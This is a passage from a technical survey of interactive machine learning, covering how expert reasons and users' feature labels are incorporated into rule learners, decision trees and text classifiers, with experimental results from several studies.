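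Možina's general definition would rule this out, since it requires every derivation of an explained example's class to use the expert's reasons. ABCN2 guarantees only that one rule does. The prediction for Miss White then depends on how the system combines its rules. Možina, Guid and colleagues (2008), in *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning*, used the rule with the highest estimated probability for each class. If the hair rule has the higher estimate, the rule with the expert's reason won't affect the prediction.

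### Correcting for luck in the search

Estimates of a rule's accuracy tend to be too high because the algorithm selects the best of many candidates. Suppose a bank decides by tossing a coin and every candidate rule covers five applicants. Each rule has a 1 in 32 chance of covering only approvals. If the algorithm tries 100 such rules, and we treat them as independent, the chance that at least one will look perfect is 96 percent. If an expert's reason leaves only five rules to try, the chance falls to 15 percent.

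Možina demonstrated the problem on 300 artificial datasets in which he knew the true accuracy of every rule. In each one, the search found a rule that was right about every training example it covered. The true accuracies of these rules were spread between 0.5 and 1.

When all the rules come from equally wide searches, their estimates are inflated to a similar degree, so comparing them is roughly fair. A rule that starts from an expert's reason comes from a narrower search, so it is less likely to score well by chance. Its estimate is therefore more realistic, but looks worse next to the other rules' inflated estimates.

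Možina's remedy, extreme value correction, measures how high a score the search can reach by chance. Before learning, the algorithm shuffles the class labels among the examples, which destroys any real connection between features and classes. It then runs the search and records the best score. It repeats this about 100 times for each rule length and fits a Fisher–Tippett distribution to the recorded scores. The distribution has a location μ, which rises as the search considers more rules, and a spread β.

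The score is the likelihood ratio statistic (LRS), which compares the observed number of cases in four groups with the number expected if the rule were irrelevant:

LRS = 2 × Σ observed × ln(observed / expected)

The four groups are the positive and negative cases that the rule covers and those that it doesn't. In Možina's worked example, half of 20 cases are positive, and a rule with two conditions covers ten cases, eight of them positive. The expected number in each group is five, so the score is 2 × (8 ln 8/5 + 2 ln 2/5 + 2 ln 2/5 + 8 ln 8/5), or 7.7.

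A single rule chosen in advance would have only about a 0.5 percent chance of scoring that high by luck. For the best rule from a search with μ = 3 and β = 2, the chance is much larger:

1 − exp(−exp(−(7.7 − 3) / 2)) ≈ 0.09

The algorithm then finds the score that a single rule chosen in advance would have a 9 percent chance of exceeding, which is 2.9. It replaces 7.7 with 2.9 and works backwards to the number of positive cases that would produce this lower score, which is just under seven out of ten. This lowers the rule's estimated accuracy from 0.8 to about 0.7.

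When a rule contains an expert's reason, the algorithm corrects only for the conditions it found itself. If the expert had supplied both conditions in the example, the algorithm would not have searched for any, and the estimate would stay at 0.8. If the expert had supplied one, the algorithm would correct only for its search for the other.

The correction also changes how ABCN2 moves from one rule to the next. The values of μ and β depend on the dataset's size and class balance, so removing covered examples after each rule would make them outdated. The revised version keeps all the examples and records the estimated accuracy of the best rule covering each one. A new rule has to improve on that figure for at least one example.

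Možina tested the correction on 25 standard datasets without any arguments. The corrected estimates were significantly closer to the rules' accuracy on held-out data than uncorrected estimates or those adjusted by a common family of formulas that includes Laplace's. The rules were not significantly better at ranking cases from most to least likely to be positive. The results support using the correction to estimate accuracy, but they do not show how much it helps when experts give reasons. Možina also warns that the correction can penalise a rule too heavily if the rule is nearly always right or far better than its competitors.

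### Choosing which cases to ask about

Experts do not have time to explain every training example. The system therefore looks for examples that it cannot explain without help, which Možina calls critical examples, and asks about them one at a time:

1. The algorithm learns rules from the examples and any arguments attached so far.
2. It finds the example whose class the rules predict worst.
3. It asks the expert, "Why is this example in the class as given?" If the expert doesn't know, it looks for another critical example.
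4. Someone translates the answer into conditions on the table's columns and attaches it to the example, adding a column if the answer mentions something new.
5. The algorithm learns again and looks for a counterexample, a case from another class to which the new reason wrongly extends. If it finds one, it asks the expert to explain the difference, adds the answer to the argument and checks again. Otherwise it returns to the first step.

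In the second step, the system uses cross-validation to avoid testing rules on the examples that produced them. It divides the examples into, say, ten parts and predicts each part using rules learned from the other nine. It repeats this with different divisions, for instance four times, and picks the example with the highest average error.

To find counterexamples, the algorithm compares the rules it learned before the expert's latest argument with those it learned afterwards. A counterexample meets three conditions: it belongs to a different class from the critical example, the new rules predict it less well than the old ones did, and the new rules use the expert's reason to classify it.

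Suppose the bank's table recorded only whether each applicant was rich and had a regular job. Miss White and Mrs Brown would then have identical entries, although the bank approved Miss White and refused Mrs Brown. If the expert explains Miss White's approval by her regular job, ABCN2 learns a rule that classifies her and Miss Silver correctly but Mrs Brown incorrectly. No column distinguishes Miss White from Mrs Brown, so the algorithm cannot correct the rule by itself. It presents Mrs Brown to the expert as a counterexample, and the expert explains that the bank refused her because her account was negative. The bank then adds a column for account status, and the argument for Miss White becomes "because she has a regular job and a positive account".

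The expert did not have to foresee this exception when giving the first reason. Similarly, when Možina and colleagues asked two chess experts why certain bishops were bad, a counterexample led the experts to mention pawns that their first answer had left out. The expert may also have to answer only a few questions. In an experiment with artificial decisions about a welfare benefit, Možina reports that the loop ran out of critical examples after the expert had explained seven of 1,680 training cases.

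Critical examples can reveal mistakes in the data. After the tortoise, the next problematic reptile was the sea snake, which should have fitted the new rule but didn't because the table wrongly listed it as not breathing air. An example with an incorrect label could come up in the same way, because good rules would predict that label badly.

Unlike Raghavan and colleagues' text classifier, which selected the documents it was least certain about for people to label, this system already has the labels, so it can pick cases where the rules make confident but wrong predictions. The worst prediction is not always the most useful one to discuss, because it may concern a very unusual case whose explanation would help with no others. Možina suggests grouping the critical examples and asking about one from a large group, but he had not found a reliable way to do this.

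The table must also contain a counterexample for the loop to expose a reason that is too broad, so the loop cannot expose an irrelevant condition that happens to fit every case in it. For example, if ABCN2 had learned to approve applicants who are blond and have a regular job, none of the five people would contradict that rule.

### Putting the reason into a decision tree

In a decision tree, a reason is harder to confine to one case because each question affects every case that reaches it. Dix and colleagues require that a stated criterion appear somewhere above the leaf where the tree classifies the explained case. They sketch three ways to do this with ID3 and its successor C4.5, but tested none of them.

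The mildest way to use the reason is to give its criterion extra weight when the algorithm chooses questions, as in the earlier example of balance and title. In the table of credit applicants, "Is the applicant blond?" separates approvals from refusals completely and lowers the entropy by 0.97. "Does the applicant have a regular job?" lowers it by only 0.02, because having a job is informative here only in combination with the account. The job question would therefore need a weight of nearly 50 to be chosen first.

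The second option is to force the job criterion to the top of the tree. The tree would then apply it to every applicant, although the expert gave the reason only for Miss White. As Dix and colleagues point out, this turns a local reason into a global one. Mr Bond and Mr Grey, who have no regular jobs, now form a group of two. Account status separates them perfectly, because the forced split has removed from their group the three cases that would have made it look less decisive. The algorithm could therefore learn a policy nobody suggested, approving people without regular jobs if their accounts are negative.

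The difficulty increases when experts explain several cases. If Mr Bond received credit because he is rich, the question of whether an applicant is rich must also go near the top of the tree. Three yes-or-no questions asked of everyone would split the applicants into as many as eight groups, leaving fewer examples in each for learning the rest of the tree.

A question at the top of the tree also may not affect any of the decisions. Below the question about jobs, the tree could check whether the applicants in each group are blond and approve those who are. Miss White's regular job would then appear above her leaf, as required, but the tree would make the same decisions as the original rule about hair.

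The third option is to build the tree normally and insert the criterion afterwards. The algorithm starts at the leaf containing the explained case and moves up to the nearest question reached by people both with and without the stated property. It puts the new question just above that point and rebuilds everything below. Because both kinds of people reach the new question, it always divides them into two groups.

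Suppose the bank's tree first separates business customers from private ones, and our five applicants are all private customers, whom it then sorts by hair. The algorithm would insert the question about jobs between these two questions. The reason would then apply only to private customers, whereas at the top of the tree it would apply to business customers too. It would still apply to Mr Bond and Mr Grey, because its scope depends on the structure of the existing tree rather than on how similar other applicants are to Miss White. If hair were the tree's only question, the algorithm would insert the new question at the top, and the third option would give the same result as the second.

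Rules avoid part of this problem because they are independent of one another. Sikora, Wróbel and Gudyś (2018) note in *GuideR* that a user can change one rule without affecting the others, whereas changing a question in a decision tree means revising everything beneath it.

### Reasons in other kinds of model

Logistic regression also tends to apply a reason given for one case to other cases. Suppose an expert says that a patient has a disease because a measurement is high. Možina suggests requiring the weight on that measurement to be positive, but acknowledges that the constraint would apply to every patient. To keep the reason local, he suggests dividing the patients into groups and fitting a separate regression for each.

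Možina also describes a way to add reasons to a model without redesigning how it learns. ABCN2 first learns rules only for the explained examples. An algorithm called PILAR then compares each rule's estimate with a second model's average prediction for the cases the rule covers, and adjusts that model where the two differ significantly. Druck and colleagues similarly match a model's average predictions to expected proportions, but their targets apply to all the documents containing one word rather than the cases covered by a whole rule. Možina considers the PILAR approach a limited substitute for building reasons into the learning process, because the rules correct the model only slightly and in a few places.

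### Rules and preferences for the whole task

In GuideR, the user tells the algorithm what rules about the whole task should look like. GuideR learns rules one at a time, as CN2 does, but the user can supply three kinds of guidance. Initial rules must appear in the model, either unchanged or with further conditions added. For preferred conditions or features, the user can specify how many rules should use each one. GuideR can't use forbidden conditions or features in anything it adds automatically. Initial rules take priority over preferences, and both take priority over prohibitions. After finishing a rule, GuideR deletes conditions that don't improve it, except those the user supplied.

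A user could give GuideR the initial rule "if the applicant has a regular job, approve" and let the algorithm extend it. For the bank's five applicants, the result could be the same as with ABCN2. But ABCN2 must produce a rule that covers Miss White, while GuideR could add a condition that excludes her. Likewise, a user who asks for "regular job" to appear in one rule doesn't choose which applicants that rule will cover.

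Sikora and colleagues designed the system for people who want to test a general hypothesis about their data, which they note argument-based learning does not allow. They tried it on records of 2,584 eight-hour shifts in coal mines, 170 of which preceded a shift with a strong tremor. They scored the rules by multiplying the share of dangerous shifts detected by the share of safe shifts correctly passed, then taking the square root. They used tenfold cross-validation and drew on expert knowledge about mining to choose several kinds of guidance.

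| Guidance | Score | Significantly different from no guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.708 | – |
| Only two fixed rules, based on a count of seismic pulses | 0.627 | Yes, worse |
| Prefer the pulse count | 0.711 | No |
| Prefer the pulse count and two energy measurements | 0.690 | No |
| Use an existing hazard assessment in each rule | 0.580 | Yes, worse |
| Forbid features from geophones | 0.701 | No |
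| Forbid features from seismometers | 0.622 | Yes, worse |

None of the six kinds of guidance significantly improved the score, and three lowered it. The two fixed rules did provide a much simpler model than the 67 rules the automatic method produced from the full dataset. They predicted danger when the most active sensor had recorded at least 750 pulses in the previous shift. This warning was correct 15 percent of the time, compared with a base rate of under 7 percent, but it missed 89 of the 170 dangerous shifts. The experiment shows that GuideR can follow a user's instructions and measure any resulting drop in the score. Every instruction applied to the whole dataset, so the experiment didn't test whether reasons attached to individual shifts would have done better.

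### Generating cases around the explained one

Dix and colleagues also mention a possible method for deep neural networks, which have no readable rule or question to constrain. The system could generate many artificial cases close to the explained one, label them according to the user's criterion, and then train as usual on the real and artificial cases together. They describe this idea in only a clause, but the bank's table shows how it might work.

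The system could make copies of Miss White and change one column in each. A copy with brown hair would keep her regular job, so the system would label it "approve". It would label a copy without a job "refuse". Both copies contradict the rule about blond hair, whereas none of the five real applicants did. Artificial cases like these would supply the kind of evidence missing from the employee table, which had no accountant on a low salary, for example.

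The size of the cloud determines how widely the reason applies. If the system changes two columns at once, one copy has a negative account and brown hair, making it identical to Mrs Brown. The criterion would label this copy "approve", although the bank refused her. A smaller cloud would avoid the contradiction but influence fewer predictions.

The system also has to assume more than the expert said. "Because she has a regular job" does not necessarily mean the bank would have refused Miss White without one, and Mr Bond received credit with no regular job. Asking the expert to check some of the artificial cases would help, but each check would take about as much effort as supplying another label.

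## How much accuracy has human input added?

If a model improves after someone has explained a case, the explanation may have provided information that the labels did not. But the person may also have suggested a new data column that would have helped any algorithm, or may simply have put in more time than anyone spent on the comparison model, time that could have gone into labelling more examples. Most researchers test on cases from the same collection as the training data, but testing on data from another source can show whether the person's input made the model less dependent on accidental patterns.

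### Labelling words instead of documents

According to Das and colleagues' summary of a 2006 study by Raghavan and colleagues, people took about a fifth as long to label a feature (a word) as to label a document, and feature labels helped most when the training set was small. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2005) had already reported in *InterActive Feature Selection* that asking people about words as well as documents significantly speeds up active learning, in which the system picks the documents for a person to label.

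Raghavan and colleagues saw significant potential to improve on ordinary active learning if an oracle names the most predictive words. The oracle is a program that stands in for a person and uses the correct labels to choose words. Their study and Settles's work on DUALIST also included real people, but Das and colleagues note that only a handful took part and that some of them knew machine learning.

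The time saved also depends on how people find the words. Raghavan and colleagues' participants judged words from a list that the researchers had computed in advance. Das and colleagues asked people to find words themselves by reading messages, which is already most of the work of labelling them. These participants produced an average of 32 suggestions in up to 12 minutes, or about one every 22 seconds.

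### What ideal word labels can add

In 2013, Das and colleagues tested feature labels on six text collections to estimate how much such labels could achieve at best. They trained each model on six labelled documents per class and had an oracle supply ten words per class. The oracle picked words with high information gain over the entire collection, including the test documents. The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes, and repeated each test on 30 random splits of the data.

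The table shows the results for the paper's own method, locally weighted logistic regression, with and without the word labels. It also shows the effect of using unlabelled documents.

| Collection | Labelled training documents | Neither addition | Word labels | Unlabelled documents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup messages | 24 | 0.652 | 0.777 | 0.789 | 0.900 |
| Reuters news (ModApte) | 24 | 0.774 | 0.844 | 0.723 | 0.840 |
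| Reuters news (RCV1) | 30 | 0.554 | 0.660 | 0.512 | 0.644 |
| Texts by industry sector | 42 | 0.396 | 0.603 | 0.430 | 0.703 |
| University web pages | 18 | 0.670 | 0.815 | 0.452 | 0.745 |
| Film reviews | 12 | 0.628 | 0.747 | 0.468 | 0.691 |

Word labels raised the score on all six collections, by 0.07 to 0.21. Unlabelled documents were much less reliable and lowered the score on four. The oracle's words also improved two other methods, raising the score of naive Bayes by 0.11 to 0.21 and that of a support vector machine that combined scaling with artificial documents by 0.08 to 0.22.

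Much of the benefit came from knowing which class a word indicates. Scaling the counts of the chosen words, which ignores the class, raised the support vector machine's score by an average of 0.06 across the six collections. Artificial documents, which use the class, raised it by an average of 0.12 with the same words and training documents. A user who marks "puck" as relevant may therefore help the model about half as much as one who says that "puck" indicates hockey.

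The gain also depends on how well the model does without help. Wong and colleagues reported in 2011 that word labels raised their method's score on the ModApte news from 0.545 to 0.824. The 2013 analysis used the same four topics and almost the same number of documents, but the score rose only from 0.774 to 0.844. The models with word labels performed about equally well in both years, but the gain shrank from 0.28 to 0.07 because the model without them had improved. The later article does not explain that improvement.

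The researchers also used a development set of 100 labelled documents, at least twice as many as in any of the training sets, to choose the settings of most of the algorithms. A user who had labelled those documents could have trained the model on them. The scores in the table therefore do not show that providing ten words per class improves accuracy more than spending the same time labelling documents.

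### Words chosen by 43 people

Das and colleagues then replaced the oracle with 43 people, 39 of them students. They excluded computer science students and anyone with a background in machine learning or human-computer interaction. Each participant saw 24 newsgroup messages, already sorted into four topics, and highlighted any text that might help a computer sort future messages. This time the researchers chose the algorithms' settings with only 24 further labelled messages, which is closer to what a real user could provide.

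The participants' suggestions improved all three of the methods that learned only from labelled messages, but by less than the oracle's words did, with a shortfall of up to about 0.10. On the newsgroup messages, the oracle's words had raised the three methods' scores by 0.11 to 0.17, so for at least one method real users may have provided only a small part of the possible benefit. Naive Bayes performed best with the participants' suggestions. Wong and colleagues' 2011 plot of results for each of the same 43 participants showed that some people's suggestions lowered the score, and that the losses were larger with the support vector machine than with locally weighted logistic regression.

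Participants could highlight single words, phrases, punctuation and combinations of separate words. The algorithm lacked about 40 percent of the features they suggested. The table lists the main types of feature with their average information gain.

| Type of suggestion | Example | Average number per person | Average information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word the algorithm already used | "sale" | 19.4 | 0.040 |
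| Phrase | "space shuttle" | 6.0 | 0.048 |
| Separate words in the same message | "cold" with "flu" | 4.1 | 0.011 |
| Text with punctuation | "for sale" with "$" | 2.7 | 0.056 |

Combinations of separate words were the least informative, probably because few messages contain both words. Das and colleagues tested the models with and without the new features, which raised the average score only slightly. Most of the improvement therefore came from people assigning classes to words the algorithm already had. The support vector machine's gain, however, was statistically significant only with the new features.

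The participants' suggestions had an average information gain of 0.035, compared with 0.078 for the oracle's words. People tended to choose words close in meaning to the topic. Das and colleagues measured this closeness with ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge, and found that it explained only about 4 percent of the variation in information gain. A word can describe a topic well but help little with sorting because it is too rare or appears in several topics.

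The oracle's best word for medicine was "writes", which no participant chose. In newsgroups, this word often appears in the line that introduces a quoted message, so it probably reflected the number of replies in the medical group. It would be of little use for recognising medical texts elsewhere. The participants may therefore have fallen short partly because they left out words that are useful only within this collection. Das and colleagues tested the models only on other messages from the same newsgroups, where such words still help.

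The experiment also leaves open whether participants would have improved the model more by labelling more messages instead of features. The comparison models learned from the same 24 messages but received no extra labelled messages for the 12 minutes that participants spent highlighting text. The results show only that ordinary people's feature labels can improve a model when labelled messages are scarce.

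### Adding unlabelled messages

The weaknesses in people's suggestions mattered more when the algorithms also used unlabelled messages. With the oracle's words, Druck and colleagues' generalised expectation method scored 0.823 on the newsgroup messages, and a support vector machine that used word labels to provisionally label unlabelled messages scored 0.809. A support vector machine that learned only from the labelled messages scored 0.635.

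The ranking changed when the words came from the 43 participants. The support vector machine with provisional labels did worse than the ordinary one, so users would have been better off if the system had ignored their suggestions. Generalised expectation did worst. Das and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on feature labels, because the version they tested did not learn from any labelled messages. They add that the method had performed very well in earlier work where the system suggested which features people should label, guidance that their own participants did not have.

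Locally weighted logistic regression did better with unlabelled messages than without them, and with the full set of suggestions it significantly outperformed the other methods that used unlabelled data. Naive Bayes also stayed above its starting accuracy, but it did slightly worse than the version that used only labelled messages. The same suggestions could therefore help or harm a model depending on the algorithm, and the results with ideal words did not predict which.

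### Using students' comments to sort email

In the 2007 study by Stumpf and colleagues, the 13 students whose comments on Enron emails appeared in the first section also corrected the folders that the algorithms had chosen. They disagreed with the algorithm on 28 percent of the messages, rightly on 22 percent and wrongly on 6 percent, judged by where the mailbox's owner had filed them. After the corrections, 71 to 72 percent of the messages were in the owner's folder, whichever kind of explanation the students had seen.

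Those corrections changed labels but did not teach the algorithms anything. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, later used the students' comments about words to retrain a naive Bayes classifier. They kept only two folders, Personal and Enron News. They trained each model on 50 labelled messages and one student's feedback on some of another 11, then tested it on 371 others. The comparison model used the student's corrected folders but ignored the comments.

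The researchers tried two ways of using the comments. One turned them into constraints. The algorithm deleted any word a student had rejected, gave a positive weight to any word a student had endorsed, and tried to make each endorsed word a better predictor of the folder than the ten most informative words the student had not mentioned. Varying the strength of these requirements made little difference to the results.

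The other method, user co-training, treated the student's words as a second classifier. For each unlabelled message, the algorithm scored every folder by counting how many of the student's words for that folder appeared in the message and multiplying the count by the naive Bayes classifier's confidence in the folder. It then added to the training data the ten messages for which one folder's score most clearly exceeded the others, labelling each with its highest-scoring folder.

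The table shows the average percentage of messages the model sorted correctly when it used students' comments on keyword explanations. It groups the students by how well the model did with their corrected folders alone. The constraint column uses the mildest setting.

| Corrected folders alone | Students | With constraints | With user co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 4 | 55 | 76 |
| 65 | 5 | 52 | 72 |
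| 82 | 4 | 72 | 83 |
| All students: 64 | 13 | 59 | 77 |

Constraints lowered average accuracy by about 5 percentage points, although they helped some students. Stumpf and colleagues found several causes. Students often endorsed words that the classifier had already learned, such as "enron" for Enron News. Some students suggested too few words to change its decisions, and some constraints forced the classifier to use poor weights. When students commented on explanations that showed a similar email, constraints lowered average accuracy by about 3 points.

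User co-training improved the results for 11 of the 13 students, with the largest gains where the corrected folders had produced the worst models. To check whether the unlabelled messages alone were responsible, the researchers also ran ordinary co-training, which uses such messages without the students' words. It scored slightly lower than the comparison model. The improvement therefore depended on the students' words, which helped only in combination with the unlabelled messages.

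However, 283 of the 371 test messages belonged in the Personal folder. A program that put every message there would have been right 76 percent of the time, almost exactly the average for user co-training. The students' words greatly improved some very poor models, but only eight of the 13 resulting models were more accurate than this program, and five were less accurate. Stumpf and colleagues reported only accuracy, so it is unclear how well the models recognised the rarer Enron News messages.

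The evidence for user co-training is also weaker than 13 separate comparisons would provide. The model that used only corrected folders had one of just three scores for each student (44, 65 or 82 percent), presumably because many students had corrected the same small batches of messages. With comments on similar emails, user co-training raised the average from 64 to 68 percent, but the improvement was not statistically significant. One student's model fell from 65 to 30 percent. The researchers could not find a pattern that explained the method's failures.

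### Reasons and new columns in chess

The experiments on text mostly used labels that apply to a word wherever it occurs. In 2008, Možina and colleagues instead tested reasons given for individual cases, using chess positions and the argument-based rule learner ABCN2. Two members of the research team, a chess master and a woman grandmaster, judged the black bishop in 200 positions from real games and rated it bad in 78. ABCN2 learned rules from 100 of the positions, and the researchers tested them on the other 100. A program that labeled every bishop "not bad" would have been right about 61 percent of the time.

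ABCN2 initially classified 72 percent of the test positions correctly, using the roughly 100 measurements that the chess program Crafty makes of a position. Over eight rounds of questions, the experts gave seven arguments and the team added five new columns, after which accuracy reached 95 percent. The area under the curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad bishop as worse than a randomly chosen good one, rose from 0.80 to 0.97.

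The new columns added the experts' judgments about chess, not just more data of the same kind. Crafty's existing measure of a bishop's mobility counted every piece that blocked its path. When the experts said that a bishop was not bad because pawns did not seriously restrict it, the team programmed a column that counted only pawns as obstacles. Another column scored the player's own pawns on squares of the bishop's colour, using values the experts helped set. With these two columns, ABCN2 found a rule that covered 39 training positions, none of which contained a bad bishop.

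To separate the effect of the arguments from that of the new columns, Možina and colleagues gave the same columns to ordinary CN2, the decision-tree learner C4.5 and logistic regression. All three improved, but ABCN2 was still more accurate. Part of its 23-point gain therefore came from columns that any algorithm could use, and the arguments appear to have added the rest. Možina and colleagues did not report a statistical test of ABCN2's advantage over the other three. With only 100 test positions, a score of 95 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, so a lead of a few points could easily be due to chance.

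Counting the columns separately also understates what asking the experts for reasons achieved. The experts had found a bad bishop too difficult to define in general terms. They came up with the columns when the system prompted them to explain particular positions and compare them with counterexamples. Another algorithm could then use those columns, but someone would first have needed a way to discover them.

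The process also required a programmer to turn each of the experts' new ideas into a column, which was not always practical. In one position, the experts said that the bishop was not bad because, together with the queen, it threatened the opponent's king. The team judged that describing such threats would take several very sophisticated columns, and the system moved on to another counterexample. Možina and colleagues do not compare the process with spending the same time labelling more positions. As in the newsgroup study, the test cases came from the same collection as the training cases, and the same experts had judged both.

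### When the data change

Human input may be more valuable when the model will face data from a different source. A 2016 experiment tested this with LIME, a technique that explains a classifier's decision about a document by listing the words that influenced it most. LIME's developers trained a support vector machine to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism. Because these messages contain clues that have little to do with religion, such as headers and authors' names, the developers collected 819 web pages on each subject as a second test. They also trained a second version of the classifier after removing many of the misleading words themselves.

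| Classifier | Correct on newsgroup messages | Correct on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| After the researchers removed words | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier was only slightly better than chance (50%) on the web pages. Removing words raised its accuracy there by almost 12 points but lowered it by more than 5 points on the newsgroup messages. Testing only on the newsgroup messages would have made removing the words look like a mistake.

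The researchers then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to improve the original classifier. The workers were not machine-learning experts and did not know about the web pages. Each worker saw ten messages, with ten influential words for each, and marked the words that the classifier should stop using. Ten people did this in the first round, producing ten new classifiers. Five people then examined each of those, and another five examined each of the resulting 50, producing 250 final classifiers.

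The deletions improved average accuracy on the web pages. They helped more when the system chose messages whose explanations together covered many important words than when it chose messages at random. People deleted an average of 200 words over three rounds with the first method and 157 with random selection. Each round took an average of 3.6 minutes, so three people could produce an improved classifier in just under 11 minutes of work.

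The gain came from these workers' judgement that certain words were irrelevant, since they added no columns or labels. The experiment did not compare this with spending 11 minutes labelling web pages. Those labels might have helped more because they would have come from the new source, but collecting them requires knowing what the new source will be. The workers only needed to recognise that a name or some header text has nothing to do with religion. The researchers had also chosen a collection with known flaws, and people may find less to remove from cleaner data.

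Penalties on a model's gradients are meant to improve neural networks in a similar way. In the toy images that Ross and colleagues used in 2017, marking the corners as irrelevant switched the network from the rule about the corners to the rule about the top row. The switch would not improve accuracy on new images where both rules still hold. A network trained with the marks would stay accurate if the corner colours later became random, but one trained without them would do better if the top row changed instead.

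## When does human feature selection make a model worse?

In the experiments on word labels, people gave advice without seeing how it affected the model's score. Many interactive tools show the score after each change, so a user can remove a word and keep the change if the model seems to improve. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, suspected that this leads people to fix one detail at a time and neglect the model as a whole. Users might put too much trust in their own sense of which words matter, or they might try to raise a score that partly reflects chance patterns in the data. Wu and colleagues studied both risks in sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative.

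### Weighing a word against a score

Wu and colleagues first asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark 56 words from film reviews as relevant or not relevant. For each word, a worker saw ten short extracts containing it and two invented scores between 50 and 100, presented as a model's performance with and without the word. There was no model, and the scores were chosen to agree with common sense for some words and contradict it for others. For example, the scores for "awful" were 97 with the word and 51 without it, while those for "amazing" were 52 and 94.

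To estimate what the workers already knew, the researchers used SentiWordNet, a dictionary that rates how positive or negative words are. They ignored the sign, so "awful" and "amazing" both count as strongly emotional. With |P| for this strength and ΔS for the score with the word minus the score without it, the formula that best fitted the workers' decisions was:

log-odds of "relevant" = −1.301 + 1.061 ΔS + 3.464 |P| − 0.621 ΔS |P|

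The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that a worker marks the word relevant divided by the chance that they don't, so zero means an even chance. Wu and colleagues rescaled both measures before fitting the formula. If the largest possible value of each is 1, the formula gives these chances that a typical worker marks a word relevant.

| Type of word | Score much higher without it | No difference | Score much higher with it |
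|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9% | 21% | 44% |
| Strongly emotional | 85% | 90% | 93% |

Workers relied mainly on the word itself. They were more likely to reject a neutral word than keep it, even when the score most strongly recommended keeping it, and the strongest recommendation to drop an emotional word had little effect on their decisions. The last term in the formula is negative, which means the score influenced decisions about emotional words less than decisions about neutral ones. Workers took longer to decide when the score conflicted with the word, which shows that they did notice the scores.

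### Editing a real model

Wu and colleagues then recruited 25 people from their university who had taken a machine-learning course or built models themselves. This time the scores came from a real classifier, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each participant's model learned from 400 film reviews and started with about 6,460 features, each a single word or a phrase of two or three words. The participant judged the 56 features with the highest information gain, one after another.

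For each of these features, the system trained one model with it and one without it, and showed the F1 scores of both on a development set of 100 reviews. If the participant chose "not relevant", the system deleted the feature and continued with the smaller model. Wu and colleagues then compared each participant's starting and final models on a separate test set of 2,500 reviews.

| Average F1 score | Before editing | After editing |
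|---|---|---|
| Development set (100 reviews) | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Test set (2,500 reviews) | 0.774 | 0.763 |

Participants saw their models improve by four points, but performance on unseen reviews fell by about one point. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.230), so the experiment shows no improvement but does not establish that editing did harm. Wu and colleagues make the stronger claim in their discussion that the practitioners degraded the models.

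The published figures also leave some doubt about the precision of the estimate. Wu and colleagues report that the change in test score had a standard deviation of 0.019 across participants, and that a 95 percent confidence interval for the average included zero. With 25 people, that standard deviation would normally give an interval from about −0.019 to −0.003, which excludes zero. One of the printed numbers may be wrong, or the significance test, which uses only the ranks of the changes, may have missed a small real loss.

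Some participants ended up with better models, but Wu and colleagues found nothing that distinguished them, such as how many words they had removed. Even the successful models got better and worse along the way. The practitioners' decisions fitted almost the same formula as the crowdworkers', with weights of 3.270 for the word's emotional strength and 1.099 for the score. Afterwards, the practitioners rated the importance of the score at only 1.96 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for their own knowledge of the word.

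### How a score can rise without the model improving

A development set of 100 reviews gives only a rough measure of performance. If a model classifies about 77 percent of all reviews correctly, its accuracy on a random 100 will typically be off by about four points, but on 2,500 by less than one. Removing one of 6,460 features probably changes accuracy by much less than four points. Random forests also involve random choices during training, so retraining without one feature can change several answers even if the feature was useless.

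Suppose that removing a useless word changes the model's answers on four development reviews, and that each change is as likely to correct a mistake as to introduce one. The number of correct answers rises by four with probability 1/16 and by two with probability 4/16. A user who removes the word only when the score rises therefore gains 0.75 correct answers on average. After ten such decisions, the expected gain is seven or eight correct answers out of 100 on the development reviews but zero on new reviews, because the removals helped only on the reviews used to choose them.

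This is overfitting to the development set. A single comparison does little harm, but using the same 100 reviews for every decision lets the lucky choices accumulate. As the user bases more decisions on those reviews, they in effect become part of the training data. If some of the removed words were useful, performance on new reviews can fall while the displayed score rises.

But the practitioners did not simply follow the score. They removed an average of 28.3 features, and the score had favoured removing about 14.2 of those. Removing the same number at random would have matched the score on about 13. Wu and colleagues do not report how much of the four-point rise came from decisions that the score influenced. Overfitting explains why the rise did not carry over to the test set, but the practitioners' own judgement also failed to improve the models.

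### The simulated users

To find out whether the result depended on their particular set-up, Wu and colleagues programmed simulated users to edit models in 97,200 runs. They repeated every combination of the following conditions 100 times:

- The simulated user judged features by emotional strength, by the development score, or by a mixture based on the practitioners' formula.
- The user deleted features, replaced single words with phrases containing them, or made whole groups of changes to correct one misclassified document at a time.
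- The texts were film reviews, tweets or emails, with the emails sorted into spam and legitimate messages.
- The sample contained 500, 1,000 or 5,000 texts, with four-fifths for training and the rest for development.
- The model was a logistic regression, a support vector machine or a random forest, each with four settings for how strongly training favoured simple models.

Each run continued until the simulated user had rejected 1,000 changes in a row, which ruled out the possibility that people had failed only because they stopped too early. None of the three ways of judging features or the three ways of editing had a significant overall effect on the test score. Wu and colleagues expected the mixture to do less harm than either source alone, but found no evidence of this.

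The amount of data made a clearer difference.

| Texts in sample | Texts used for development | Effect on test F1 | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | Small benefit (p < 0.001) | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 200 | None detected (p = 0.359) | 0.013 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | Harm (p < 0.001) | 0.009 |

The benefit with 500 texts fits the earlier finding that word labels help most when training data is scarce. With 5,000, the data provides more evidence about which words are useful, so deleting one is more likely to lose information. Overfitting to the development set is probably not the main reason for the harm, because a set of 1,000 texts gives a much steadier score than a set of 100. Sample size also affected the final scores much more than the editing did, so Wu and colleagues suggested that users might do better to label more examples.

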